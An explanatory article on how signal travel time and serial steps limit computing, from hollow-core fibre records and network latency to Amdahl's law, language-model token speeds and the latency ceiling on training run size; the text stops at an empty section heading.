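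Early hollow-core fibres, from the late 1990s on, surrounded the air with a regular lattice of tiny holes that blocked light of certain wavelengths from escaping. They never lost less than about 1 decibel per kilometre, which was too much for long links. (Ten decibels is a tenfold reduction in power.)

The newer design uses thin glass walls. Francesco Poletti of the University of Southampton compares them to a soap bubble in Physics World's *New hollow-core fibres break a 40-year limit on light transmission* (2025). A bubble looks coloured because its thin film reflects some wavelengths and lets others through. Light reflects from both surfaces of such a film. At certain wavelengths the two reflections cancel, and the light passes through the wall and leaks out. For a wall of thickness t and refractive index n, these resonant wavelengths are

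λ = 2t√(n² − 1)/m, where m = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Away from the wall's resonant wavelengths, the reflections from its two surfaces reinforce each other, and the wall acts as a mirror for light that meets it at a shallow angle. This is called anti-resonance. For a wall 500 nanometres thick with a refractive index of 1.45, the longest resonant wavelength is 1,050 nanometres. The usual telecommunications wavelength, 1,550 nanometres, is well above that.

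A single wall still leaks light, so manufacturers place tubes inside tubes, and each layer reflects some of the light that got through the one before. A wider core also reduces leakage. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (Saber and Jiang, 2026), a review by two Huawei engineers, gives the leakage as proportional to 1/R⁴, where R is the core's radius, so doubling the radius would cut leakage sixteenfold. But a wide core lets light travel in several patterns, called modes, which move at different speeds and interfere with one another at the receiver. Designers shape the tubes so that the unwanted modes leak out quickly.

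### The records for signal loss

The lowest loss in solid fibre fell only from 0.154 decibels per kilometre in 1985 to about 0.14 in 2024. Tiny variations in density, frozen into the glass as it cools, scatter some of the light, and no manufacturer has found a clearer glass suitable for fibre.

In September 2025, Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues from Microsoft and Southampton described a hollow-core fibre that loses 0.091 decibels per kilometre, in *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre*. Five sets of three nested tubes surround an air core about 29 micrometres wide. After 100 kilometres, 12 per cent of the light would remain, compared with 4 per cent in the best solid fibre and 1 per cent in a typical one that loses 0.2 decibels per kilometre.

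Losses this small are hard to measure. The team's first fibre was only 4.12 kilometres long, and different methods gave losses from 0.055 to 0.11. They then made a 15-kilometre fibre and measured how much light came through before and after they shortened it. Four such tests averaged 0.091, and a separate test with reflected pulses gave 0.095.

Whether this was the record at the time depends on whether a press release counts as evidence. The Chinese manufacturer YOFC (2025) had announced 0.05 decibels per kilometre in one that April, five months before the journal paper appeared, but with much less detail to check. Later results have beaten it. *Design of Angular-offset Interstitial-Tube-Assisted Hollow-Core Fibers with Ultrahigh Mode Purity* (2026) lists a conference report of 0.052 over 40 kilometres and 0.076 over 83. Saber and Jiang put the record at 0.040 in March 2026, again from YOFC.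 In September 2026 the company announced 0.032, according to 快科技's *创全球最低传输损耗纪录！长飞空芯光纤衰减突破至0.032dB/km* (2026). At that rate, nearly half the light would remain after 100 kilometres.

Petrovich and colleagues calculated that a version of their fibre with a 50-micrometre core could reach 0.018, but it would be stiffer and tolerate only gentle bends.

Gases in the core also absorb light at particular wavelengths. To avoid this, engineers filled a 1,007-kilometre test link in China with pure argon instead of air (崔, 2026, *一周科技热词丨创下新纪录！他们给光修了一条“气体高速公路”*). The loss across the link stayed below 0.1 decibels per kilometre.

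### The gain in speed

Hollow-core fibre needs fewer amplifiers because it loses less light, and it also carries signals faster than solid glass can. According to Saber and Jiang, light pulses travel at c/1.468 in standard fibre and c/1.003 in hollow-core fibre, which is 46 per cent faster. Microsoft puts the gain at 47 per cent and Petrovich's team at 45 per cent. A 47 per cent increase in speed cuts travel time by 32 per cent, because 1/1.47 is 0.68.

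The refractive indices imply that hollow-core fibre saves 1.55 microseconds per kilometre in each direction, and field trials agree. In a Madrid trial described in Lightwave's *Hollow Core Fiber*, a 1.386-kilometre link saved 4.287 microseconds on the round trip, or 1.55 per kilometre each way. On the Chinese test link, a signal took 3.43 milliseconds to cover 1,007 kilometres, according to Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* (2026). The same distance would have taken 4.93 milliseconds in solid fibre and 3.36 in a vacuum.

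Pulses in hollow-core fibre already travel at 99.7 per cent of the speed of light, so no future cable can shorten the delay by more than 0.3 per cent.

### Use by Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft bought Lumenisity, a Southampton company that made hollow-core fibre, in 2022. Microsoft has used the fibre in several regions of its Azure cloud network since 2023, and it cuts latency by about 33 per cent, according to Microsoft's Francisco Rey in *Microsoft Azure scales Hollow Core Fiber (HCF) production through outsourced manufacturing* (frrey, 2025). Rey also announced that two glass companies, Corning and Heraeus, would make the fibre to Microsoft's design.

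Little hollow-core fibre is in use so far. Microsoft had about 1,200 kilometres carrying live traffic in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed research team builds hollow-core cable with lowest signal loss*. Saber and Jiang's review of June 2026 gives just over 1,280 kilometres. Microsoft had announced a plan in late 2024 to deploy 15,000 kilometres within two years.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) was using hollow-core fibre to connect about ten data centres in early 2026. Matt Rehder, its vice-president for core networks, said in Fierce Network's *AWS wants more hollow core fiber than it can get* that much of the fibre factories produce is unusable, which keeps it scarce and expensive. AWS's links also need 10 to 20 per cent more amplifiers than links made of ordinary fibre, which suggests that the fibre it can buy is well short of the laboratory records. AWS's *Building resilience*,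 on Amazon's website, reports a 30 per cent improvement in latency.

Both companies value the extra distance as much as the time saved. Cloud providers often group data centres that must respond to one another within a fixed delay. If the limit is half a millisecond each way, two sites can be 102 kilometres apart with solid fibre and 149 kilometres apart with hollow-core fibre. This more than doubles the area within reach of a given site, which makes it easier to find land and electricity. For now, AWS uses hollow-core fibre only within metropolitan areas, to place data centres farther apart. Rehder expects new long-distance routes to eventually use only hollow-core fibre.

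### How much of the delay is propagation

Propagation delay, the time a signal spends travelling, is only part of a real network's latency. Each switch must also read a packet's address and forward the packet, which takes around half a microsecond in a fast data-centre switch. Sending a standard 1,500-byte packet at 100 billion bits per second adds 0.12 microseconds. On a busy link, the packet must also wait in a queue. A one-megabyte queue takes 80 microseconds to clear at that rate, in which time light travels 16 kilometres through solid fibre.

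Over short distances, equipment causes most of the delay. If a packet crosses 100 metres of solid fibre and five switches that each add half a microsecond, the switches take 2.5 microseconds and the fibre takes 0.49, about a sixth of the total. Hollow-core fibre would save 0.155 microseconds, or 5 per cent, and a modest improvement in the switches would save more. Saber and Jiang consider hollow-core fibre worth its price inside data centres for some AI workloads, but even on a 500-metre link it saves only 0.78 microseconds, less than the delay from two such switches.

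Signal travel accounts for an even smaller share of the delay inside a single computer. Fetching data from a memory chip 10 centimetres away typically takes 80 nanoseconds or more. Signals travel along the circuit board for about 1.3 nanoseconds of that time, and the electronics of the processor and memory take up the rest.

Over long distances the proportions reverse, and propagation causes most of the delay. If the same five switches connect two data centres 50 kilometres apart, the signal spends 245 microseconds in the fibre. Even if long-distance transmitters and error correction add another 20 microseconds, propagation accounts for more than 90 per cent of the total. On the Chinese test link it accounted for at least 98 per cent, since light would have taken 3.36 of the 3.43 milliseconds even in a vacuum.

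The Hibernia Express cable, which opened in 2015 and attracted financial traders, carried signals from London to New York and back in just under 59 milliseconds. Solid fibre laid along the shortest possible line would take 54.6 milliseconds, so detours and equipment added only about 8 per cent. Faster switches could save very little on this route, but hollow-core fibre would cut about 17 milliseconds. Poletti expects hollow-core fibre to replace undersea cables one day, but that would require thousands of kilometres of consistently good fibre.

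Users often wait much longer than the propagation delay because software sends several messages one after another. A browser in London that opens a secure page in New York typically makes one round trip to connect, another to agree on encryption and a third to request the page. In solid fibre, the three round trips take 164 milliseconds, while a single crossing takes 27. Reducing the number of round trips can save more time than any improvement in the cable.

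### The speed of nerve signals

Nerves carry electrical signals too, but far more slowly. Hermann von Helmholtz first measured their speed in 1850 by stimulating a frog's nerve at different distances from a muscle and timing the twitch. He found a speed of roughly 30 metres per second. The fastest human nerve fibres reach about 120 metres per second, and the slowest about 1.

A nerve fibre resembles a thin chip wire with repeaters. It is a narrow tube of salty fluid with high resistance. Its membrane has a large capacitance and leaks current, so a voltage would fade within a few millimetres unaided. Proteins in the membrane open when the voltage rises and let in charged atoms, which restore the signal. Fast fibres have a fatty insulation called myelin, which reduces both the capacitance and the leakage. These fibres restore the signal only at gaps in the myelin, about a millimetre apart.

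Light in solid fibre travels about 1.7 million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, which move at 120 metres per second. At that speed, a signal crosses a human brain, about 15 centimetres, in 1.25 milliseconds. Light travels 255 kilometres through solid fibre in the same time. Many connections between the two halves of the brain carry signals at only about 10 metres per second, so the crossing takes 15 milliseconds, during which light travels about 3,000 kilometres through the fibre.

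## Why distance and serial steps limit parallel computers

Adding processors lets a computer do more work per second, but it does not always make a given job finish sooner. Some steps are serial, meaning they cannot begin until earlier ones finish, and results take time to travel between processors.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out how severely the serial part of a job limits a parallel machine. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N processors share the rest evenly, the job runs faster by a factor of

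S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and one of those hours is serial. With 100 processors, the other 99 hours shrink to 0.99, so the job takes 1.99 hours and runs about 50 times faster. With 1,000 processors it runs 91 times faster, and with 10,000 it runs 99 times faster. No number of processors can bring the time below one hour, so the speed-up never exceeds 100.

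John Gustafson answered in 1988 that people with larger machines usually take on larger jobs. A weather forecaster might use extra processors to make a more detailed forecast instead of an earlier one. If the parallel part grows from 99 hours of work to 99,000 and the serial part stays at one hour, 1,000 processors finish in 100 hours. One processor would need 99,001 hours, so the speed-up is 990. Extra processors therefore allow more work to be done, but the original job still takes at least an hour.

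Distance adds to the serial part of a job. *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on* (2018) considers a supercomputer the size of a stadium, with about 100 metres of cable between processors. If the processors communicate only to start and finish, the machine's size makes about 10⁻¹⁰ of the job serial, which would allow a speed-up of about ten billion. If they had to stop and exchange results a million times, with the same delay each time, the serial fraction would be about 10⁻⁴ and the speed-up could not exceed about 10,000.

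A processor can avoid waiting for data if it has other work to do. According to a formula in *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (2011), the number of independent tasks it needs is the delay in fetching data multiplied by the clock frequency. With a delay of 1 microsecond, roughly the time a signal takes to make a round trip through 100 metres of cable, a 3-gigahertz processor needs 3,000 tasks to stay busy.

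### How many processors can contribute to an answer

Amdahl's law requires an estimate of how much of a job is serial. Fisher's 1988 bound, Markov's main example of a tight limit, needs no such estimate because it is based on geometry.

A processor can contribute to an answer only if its signal arrives in time. Within a time t, signals can arrive from at most a sphere of radius ct, whose volume is

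V = (4/3)π(ct)³.

Each processor takes up space, so the number that can contribute within time t grows at most as t³. If the question also starts at the centre, signals have to travel out and back, which halves the radius they can reach. In one nanosecond a signal can travel 15 centimetres out and return, so the computer can occupy at most 14 litres. In ten nanoseconds the limit is 14,000 litres, with room for 1,000 times as many processors.

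Each of those processors can perform a number of steps proportional to t, so the total work grows at most as t³ × t = t⁴. A job that takes one processor T steps therefore takes a parallel machine at least about T^(1/4) steps, ignoring constant factors. If T is a trillion, the minimum is about 1,000 steps.

Heat makes the limit tighter. A sphere ten times wider has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface, and all the heat must leave through the surface. If each processor releases a fixed amount of heat per second and each square metre of surface can carry away only a limited amount, the number of working processors grows as t². The total work then grows as t³, and the trillion-step job takes at least about 10,000 steps.

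Prada and Mali (2025), in *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, apply the same reasoning to information, which must also enter through the surface. They conclude that a three-dimensional computer needs at least about √n steps to process n independent bits, whereas Fisher's bound gives n^(1/3). The √n minimum applies when all the bits must be inside the machine at once and cross its surface together. If the bits can enter throughout the calculation, the minimum is again n^(1/3). Prada and Mali also note that a computer that erased no information could avoid the restriction on heat, but not the one on distance.

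### Algorithms that treat communication as free

Computer scientists often design parallel algorithms for an imaginary machine called the PRAM (parallel random-access machine). It has as many processors as the algorithm needs, and each can read any part of a shared memory in one step. To add a million numbers, the processors add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one sum remains. This takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

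A million physical processors holding one number each might form a cube with 100 along each side. If a message moves to a neighbouring processor in each step, a number in a corner takes about 150 steps to reach the centre. This is still far faster than adding the numbers one at a time, but the gap between the PRAM and a physical machine widens as processors are added. For 10¹⁸ numbers, the PRAM needs 60 rounds, while the corner of the cube is 1.5 million steps from the centre.

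Theorists traditionally regard a problem as efficiently parallel if a reasonable number of processors can solve it in time that grows only as a power of log n. Prada and Mali show that this definition matches their physical model only in a space with infinitely many dimensions.

Matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, has the same difficulty. Two n-by-n tables contain about n² numbers. If each processor has a small fixed memory, the machine needs about n² processors, which form a cube with sides of n^(2/3). *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) describes an algorithm whose running time also grows as n^(2/3), the minimum possible for such a machine. On a flat machine the sides have length n, so the time grows as n. The three-dimensional algorithm is of theoretical interest for now because its constant factors are far larger than those of practical methods.

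Some large scientific programs are already approaching these limits. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) models a supercomputer as a uniform material with a fixed computing density. In this model, the speed of light soon limits two common methods, the fast Fourier transform and the conjugate gradient method, even on machines much denser than today's. Every output of a fast Fourier transform depends on every input. The conjugate gradient method, which solves large sets of equations, needs a sum across the whole machine at each step.

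### The energy cost of moving data

Distance also costs energy. In a debate in *Communications of the ACM*, Bill Dally of the chip designer NVIDIA argued that the usual models of computing mislead programmers because they charge the same for an addition as for fetching data from memory. His figures for two 32-bit numbers are:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with an addition |
|---|---|---|
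| Adding the numbers | 0.02 | 1 |
| Moving them 1 millimetre | 1.9 | 95 times |
| Moving them 40 millimetres, between opposite corners of a large chip | 77 | 3,850 times |
| Fetching them from main memory | 1,300 | 65,000 times |

Moving the numbers one millimetre also takes longer than adding them, 400 picoseconds compared with 150. Almost all the energy used to access a memory goes into moving data through it. For example, a read from a 256-megabyte on-chip memory uses 58 picojoules, of which 57.4 are for communication.

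The difference is less obvious in an ordinary processor, because fetching and decoding the instruction raises the energy of an addition to about 80 picojoules. A memory access then uses only about 15 times as much. Specialised chips, including those for AI, remove most of that overhead, so moving data accounts for a larger share of the energy they use.

In Dally's example, a table of numbers is spread over 16 chips with 256 cores each. If each core adds up the numbers in its own memory and passes on the total, the job uses about 1/350 of the energy it would use if the data were placed at random. The two programs are equally good under the PRAM model. Dally proposes keeping the model but giving every processor and memory a location, and weighting each access in proportion to distance.

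Uzi Vishkin of the University of Maryland replied in *On the Model of Computation* (2022). He accepts Dally's approach for specialised chips and heavily used routines, but thinks the main obstacle to parallel computing is that too few people can program parallel computers, and that asking programmers to track distances would make this worse. He would let them write for the simple PRAM and leave the placement of data to the compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. His team built a prototype on this principle, and nearly a thousand pupils at one American high school have programmed it.

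Vishkin does not dispute that distance limits parallel computers, but he and Dally disagree about who should deal with that limit. He also concedes that Dally's model is most likely to help with tasks such as matrix multiplication, where it is known in advance which data the program will need. Most of the work in AI models is of that kind.

These energy requirements tighten the geometric limit for some programs. If every processor had to fetch data from across the machine at every step, over wires whose energy use grows with length, the heat per processor would grow with the machine's radius. The number of processors the surface could cool would then grow only as t, not t².

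### Problems that seem to need serial steps

Some problems that look serial can be solved in parallel. For example, a computer can add a list of numbers in pairs instead of keeping a running total. Nobody has found such a shortcut for some other problems.

In 1999 Ronald Rivest of MIT published a puzzle that requires squaring a number about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number hundreds of digits long. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using a thousand more processors would help very little. Rivest expected the puzzle to take 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running one ordinary processor for about three and a half years. The fixed number is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows them can get the answer almost at once, so whether a problem needs a long series of steps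 can depend on what the solver knows.

The usual theoretical example is the circuit value problem, in which the task is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates given its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, since each may depend on earlier ones. Richard Ladner showed in 1975 that this problem is P-complete, so any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a time that grows as some fixed power of the size of the input) can be efficiently rewritten as a circuit value problem. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give a fast parallel method for all of these problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

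Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many AI tasks are serial in this sense, so progress on them requires more serial computation, not just more processors. Their clearest examples are physical simulations. Idealised colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer, so a general method for skipping ahead in the simulation would also skip ahead in any computation.

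The hypothesis matters for language models because almost all of them are transformers, which pass data through a fixed number of layers. Earlier researchers had proved that one pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can perform only a fixed number of serial steps, however wide the layers are. If the common belief about P-complete problems is right, one pass cannot solve large instances of them. A chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, removes this restriction because each new token adds another pass.

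Liu and colleagues cite experiments that fit the hypothesis. On four sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of thought did better than a majority vote among several short ones that used the same total number of tokens. This does not show that every parallel method would do worse. Voting is a weak way to use parallel computing because the separate attempts cannot build on one another's partial results.

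Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory concerns the worst case. A parallel method may solve most of the cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. The theory also concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A school arithmetic question with six dependent steps is serial, but six steps are too few to be an obstacle.

### The speed of one chain of thought

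A language model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they are all available at the start. It must generate its output serially, because each token has to pass through every layer in order and the model cannot start on the next token until it has chosen the current one.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, measured how long an NVIDIA A100, a chip released in 2020, takes to multiply matrices with standard software. However small the matrices were, the multiplication took at least about 4.5 microseconds. They were studying training, but the same delay applies when a model writes. With 100 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer, each token takes at least

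100 × 2 × 4.5 microseconds = 900 microseconds,

which gives a ceiling of about 1,100 tokens per second. If communication between chips doubles the delay, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume for large training runs, the ceiling is about 560. Buying more of the same chips would let the owner run more chains at once, but it would not raise the ceiling for any one of them.

Most users get much less. NVIDIA puts popular AI agents at about 60 tokens per second, mainly because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights occupies 70 gigabytes, and an NVIDIA H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so one chip could produce at most 48 tokens per second for a single user. Eight chips sharing the weights could in principle reach 380, but they would have to combine their results at every layer.

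The fastest systems of 2026 are well above this. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives the speed of an OpenAI model on Cerebras chips. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports an independent test of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, also on Cerebras chips. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure for a smaller coding model, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports the figure claimed by Taalas, a Canadian start-up.

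| Model | Tokens per second for one user | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | Er |
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) | 981 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | Willison |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 3,431 | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | almost 17,000 | heise online |

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the Gemma result on NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that the test ran on a private system before release, while the competing figures came from services open to customers.

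The two largest models are below 1,100 tokens per second and the others are above it, partly because small models have fewer layers. The Llama model has 32, so the same calculation gives it a ceiling of about 3,500 tokens per second. Taalas claims five times that, which is possible because the 4.5 microseconds used in the calculation is an engineering figure for one chip and its software. It is not a physical limit, since light travels 1.3 kilometres in that time.

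Faster systems keep the weights close to the circuits that use them. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory. Groq 3 LPX spreads 128 gigabytes of memory over 256 chips. Before a program starts, the compiler schedules every transfer between chips to the exact clock cycle, so the chips don't have to request data or wait for a free link. They send each small piece of a result as soon as it is ready. Taalas builds the weights into the circuit, so they don't have to be loaded, but each chip can run only one model, which can be adjusted only slightly. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports about 12,000 tokens per second for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, but this figure comes from a simulation of a system with many such chips.

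Speculative decoding produces more than one token per pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would read a prompt. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

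If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, one pass yields an average of

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.4. If drafting adds 20 per cent to the time per pass, the gain is a factor of 2.8, which would raise the ceiling from 1,100 tokens per second to about 3,100. The gain is largest for predictable text, and a longer draft soon stops helping because the chance that all of it is right falls with every token.

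Another approach is to write many tokens at once, as diffusion models do by starting with random tokens and refining them together over several rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even infinitely many rounds do not add useful serial depth in the way a chain of thought does. Such a model may write quickly but still be unable to solve a problem that needs many dependent steps.

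Wires would allow much higher speeds than any of these. With the repeaters described earlier, a signal takes about 18 nanoseconds to cross a wafer 20 centimetres wide. Two hundred crossings per token, one for each matrix multiplication, would take 3.6 microseconds, allowing about 280,000 tokens per second if arithmetic took no time.

Amdahl's law also applies to an agent's other steps, such as running programs and waiting for websites. Er reports that Ultrafast mode completed a set of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than the ordinary version of the same model. The steps that the faster chips did not speed up must therefore have taken less than 18 per cent of the original time. If their share was close to 18 per cent, even instant token generation would bring little further gain.

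### Minds spread over large distances

A signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a computer of radius R, as Seth Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). For a computer the size of the Earth, this is 42 milliseconds along a straight line through the centre. A message sent through solid fibre along the surface takes about 98 milliseconds to reach the opposite side.

Whether a 98-millisecond signal delay is long depends on how fast the parts work. A signal between the two halves of a human brain can take 15 milliseconds, but a nerve cell fires a few times at most in that period. A 3-gigahertz processor completes nearly 300 million cycles in 98 milliseconds.

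If a language model were spread across the world and each of its 200 matrix multiplications needed data from the other side, it would take about 20 seconds to generate a token. Keeping a complete copy of the model at each site would let each copy run at full speed, but at 1,000 tokens per second, a copy would generate about 200 tokens before it could receive a reply from the farthest one. Lloyd concludes more generally that large computers suit work that divides into many parallel parts, and that serial work belongs in a small space.

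A planetary mind of this kind would resemble an organisation with many fast-thinking members. It could try thousands of approaches to a problem at once and lose almost no time to signal delay, since each site would report only its results. Decisions would be much slower if every site had to agree on each one before the next could start. Each decision would take at least one round trip, limiting the sites to about five per second over solid fibre, or seven over hollow-core fibre. In practice, each site would have to act on slightly outdated information or leave some decisions to a single site.

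A message from Earth takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. In that time, a copy on Mars running at 1,000 tokens per second would write between 180,000 and 1.3 million tokens, which is at least the length of a novel.

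## The latency limit on training large models

Serial steps limit a model's training as well as its writing. Developers have made training runs larger mainly by adding chips. In 2017, Google researchers trained the first transformer on 8 chips in 12 hours, while Meta used about 16,000 chips for about two months to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Few runs last more than six months, because the chips and methods would be out of date before the model came out.

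In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could become if it had to finish in three months but could use any number of chips. They calculated that beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, chips would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in time. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

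### The two serial chains

During training, the computer uses a batch of tokens to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly. This adjustment is called an update, and a large run may need millions of them.

One serial chain runs through the layers, as it does when a model writes. In training, a backward pass follows the forward pass and carries information about the errors through the layers in reverse order, again one at a time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify each layer to two matrix multiplications, since these make up most of the arithmetic. A model with L layers then needs 2L multiplications in sequence on the way forward and 2L on the way back. (The backward pass includes another 2L, which calculate the changes to the weights, but chips can do those later, when they would otherwise be idle.)

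The other chain runs from one update to the next, because each update starts from the weights the last one produced. Extra chips can share the tokens in a batch or the work of a single multiplication, but they do not shorten either chain. Only a larger batch does that, because the model then needs fewer updates to get through its training data.

### The critical batch size

A batch gives only an estimate of the best change to the weights, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a country. When the batch is small, doubling it makes each update about twice as useful, so the run needs about half as many updates. Once the estimate is good, adding more tokens to the batch hardly improves it.

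In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this. An update with batch size b reduces the loss by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit/b),

where ΔL_max is the reduction from an infinitely large batch and b_crit is the critical batch size. The number of updates needed is then proportional to 1 + b_crit/b. Multiplying by b gives the number of tokens, which is proportional to 1 + b/b_crit. *Power Lines* (2025) defines the critical batch size accordingly, as the smallest possible number of tokens divided by the smallest possible number of updates.

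| Batch size, relative to critical | Updates, relative to the minimum | Tokens, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

Increasing the batch size from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of updates by 60 per cent but uses 60 per cent more tokens. Increasing it from 4 times the critical size to 16 times cuts the number of updates by only 15 per cent and uses more than three times as many tokens.

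The critical size grows as a model improves. Just as a poll needs a much larger sample to detect a 51 to 49 split than a 70 to 30 split, training needs more tokens to determine how a model is still wrong when its predictions are nearly right. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reason that the critical size should be inversely proportional to the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the entropy of the text. Combined with the Chinchilla scaling law, this implies that the critical size grows as the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a million times more compute could use batches ten times larger.

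### Deriving the limit

Let t_L be the shortest time in which a cluster can complete one multiplication and pass on the result. One update then takes at least 4·L·t_L. The Chinchilla law recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs 20N/b updates. The whole run must fit into the available time, t_train:

4·L·t_L × 20N/b ≤ t_train,

which gives

N ≤ (b/L) × t_train/(80·t_L).

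Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, 9 microseconds per multiplication and a training run of three months, or 7.9 million seconds. Each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so the run can fit at most 2.2 billion updates, which process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP at this size.

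The compute depends on the square of N, so doubling the assumed batch size, doubling the assumed training time, or halving the assumed latency would each raise the limit fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude.

The limit also depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, because the serial chains cap the number of tokens. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens would train a model with a tenth as many parameters, and the limit would fall to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

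The batch size b and the number of layers L also increase as models grow. In the models DeepMind trained to derive the Chinchilla law, the number of layers rose roughly as N⁰·²⁷, while the sixth-root rule makes the batch size rise as N⁰·³³. These increases nearly cancel, so treating b and L as constant gives a reasonable answer. But DeepSeek's data suggest that the best batch size grows much faster, as about the cube root of compute. The limit would then be about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a training run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

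### Where chips start to waste time

The lower threshold, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, comes from bandwidth. Multiplying two square tables with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only about 3d² numbers. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. On an NVIDIA H100 working with 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes longer than the memory transfers only if the tables have more than about 900 rows. Spreading a run over more chips gives each one smaller pieces, until the chips spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them. Links between chips cause the same problem and are slower than memory.

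Engineers reduce the traffic by dividing the work in several ways at once. The developers of Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, split each batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and each multiplication 8 ways, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searches for the best division for a training run of any size. They defined the threshold as the run size above which chips fall below 80 per cent of the efficiency a single chip can sustain. The threshold was 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for H100s, slightly lower than the 3 × 10²⁸ for the older A100, because NVIDIA had sped up the arithmetic more than the links between chips.

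A developer can go past this threshold by paying more. If efficiency falls as the fourth root of the number of chips, 16 times as many chips still do 8 times as much work. At the latency limit, adding chips no longer increases the amount of work done.

Latency also leaves chips idle in runs below the latency limit. To keep every chip busy, different layers must work on different small groups of tokens at the same time, like stations on an assembly line. This takes about twice as many groups as layers, which triples the minimum time per update. The largest run that uses its chips efficiently is therefore 3² = 9 times smaller than the latency limit, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, even with unlimited bandwidth.

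### How much of the 9 microseconds is physics

Of the 9 microseconds, 4.5 are the minimum time for a multiplication on an A100, and the rest is communication between chips. Light crosses 100 metres of solid fibre in 0.5 microseconds, one-eighteenth of the 9 microseconds. If signal travel were the only delay, the limit would rise by a factor of 18², or about 300, to roughly 7 × 10³³ FLOP. The calculated limit is therefore mostly an engineering limit, although the two serial chains would remain on any hardware.

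Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction in latency, to 0.9 microseconds, is about the most that current kinds of hardware could achieve. Taalas's chip offers some support for a figure that low, because it takes about 0.9 microseconds per multiplication when running a 32-layer model at 17,000 tokens per second. But its weights are fixed, so it can't train a model, and it doesn't have to communicate with thousands of other chips. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of chip performance.

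Money and electricity are likely to stop the growth of training runs long before latency does, even though chips will become more efficient. A run at the latency limit, 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months, would take about 3 billion H100s running at full speed. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. The run would need more than 4,000 such sites, which would draw more electricity than the world now uses. Even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

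### The largest runs of 2026

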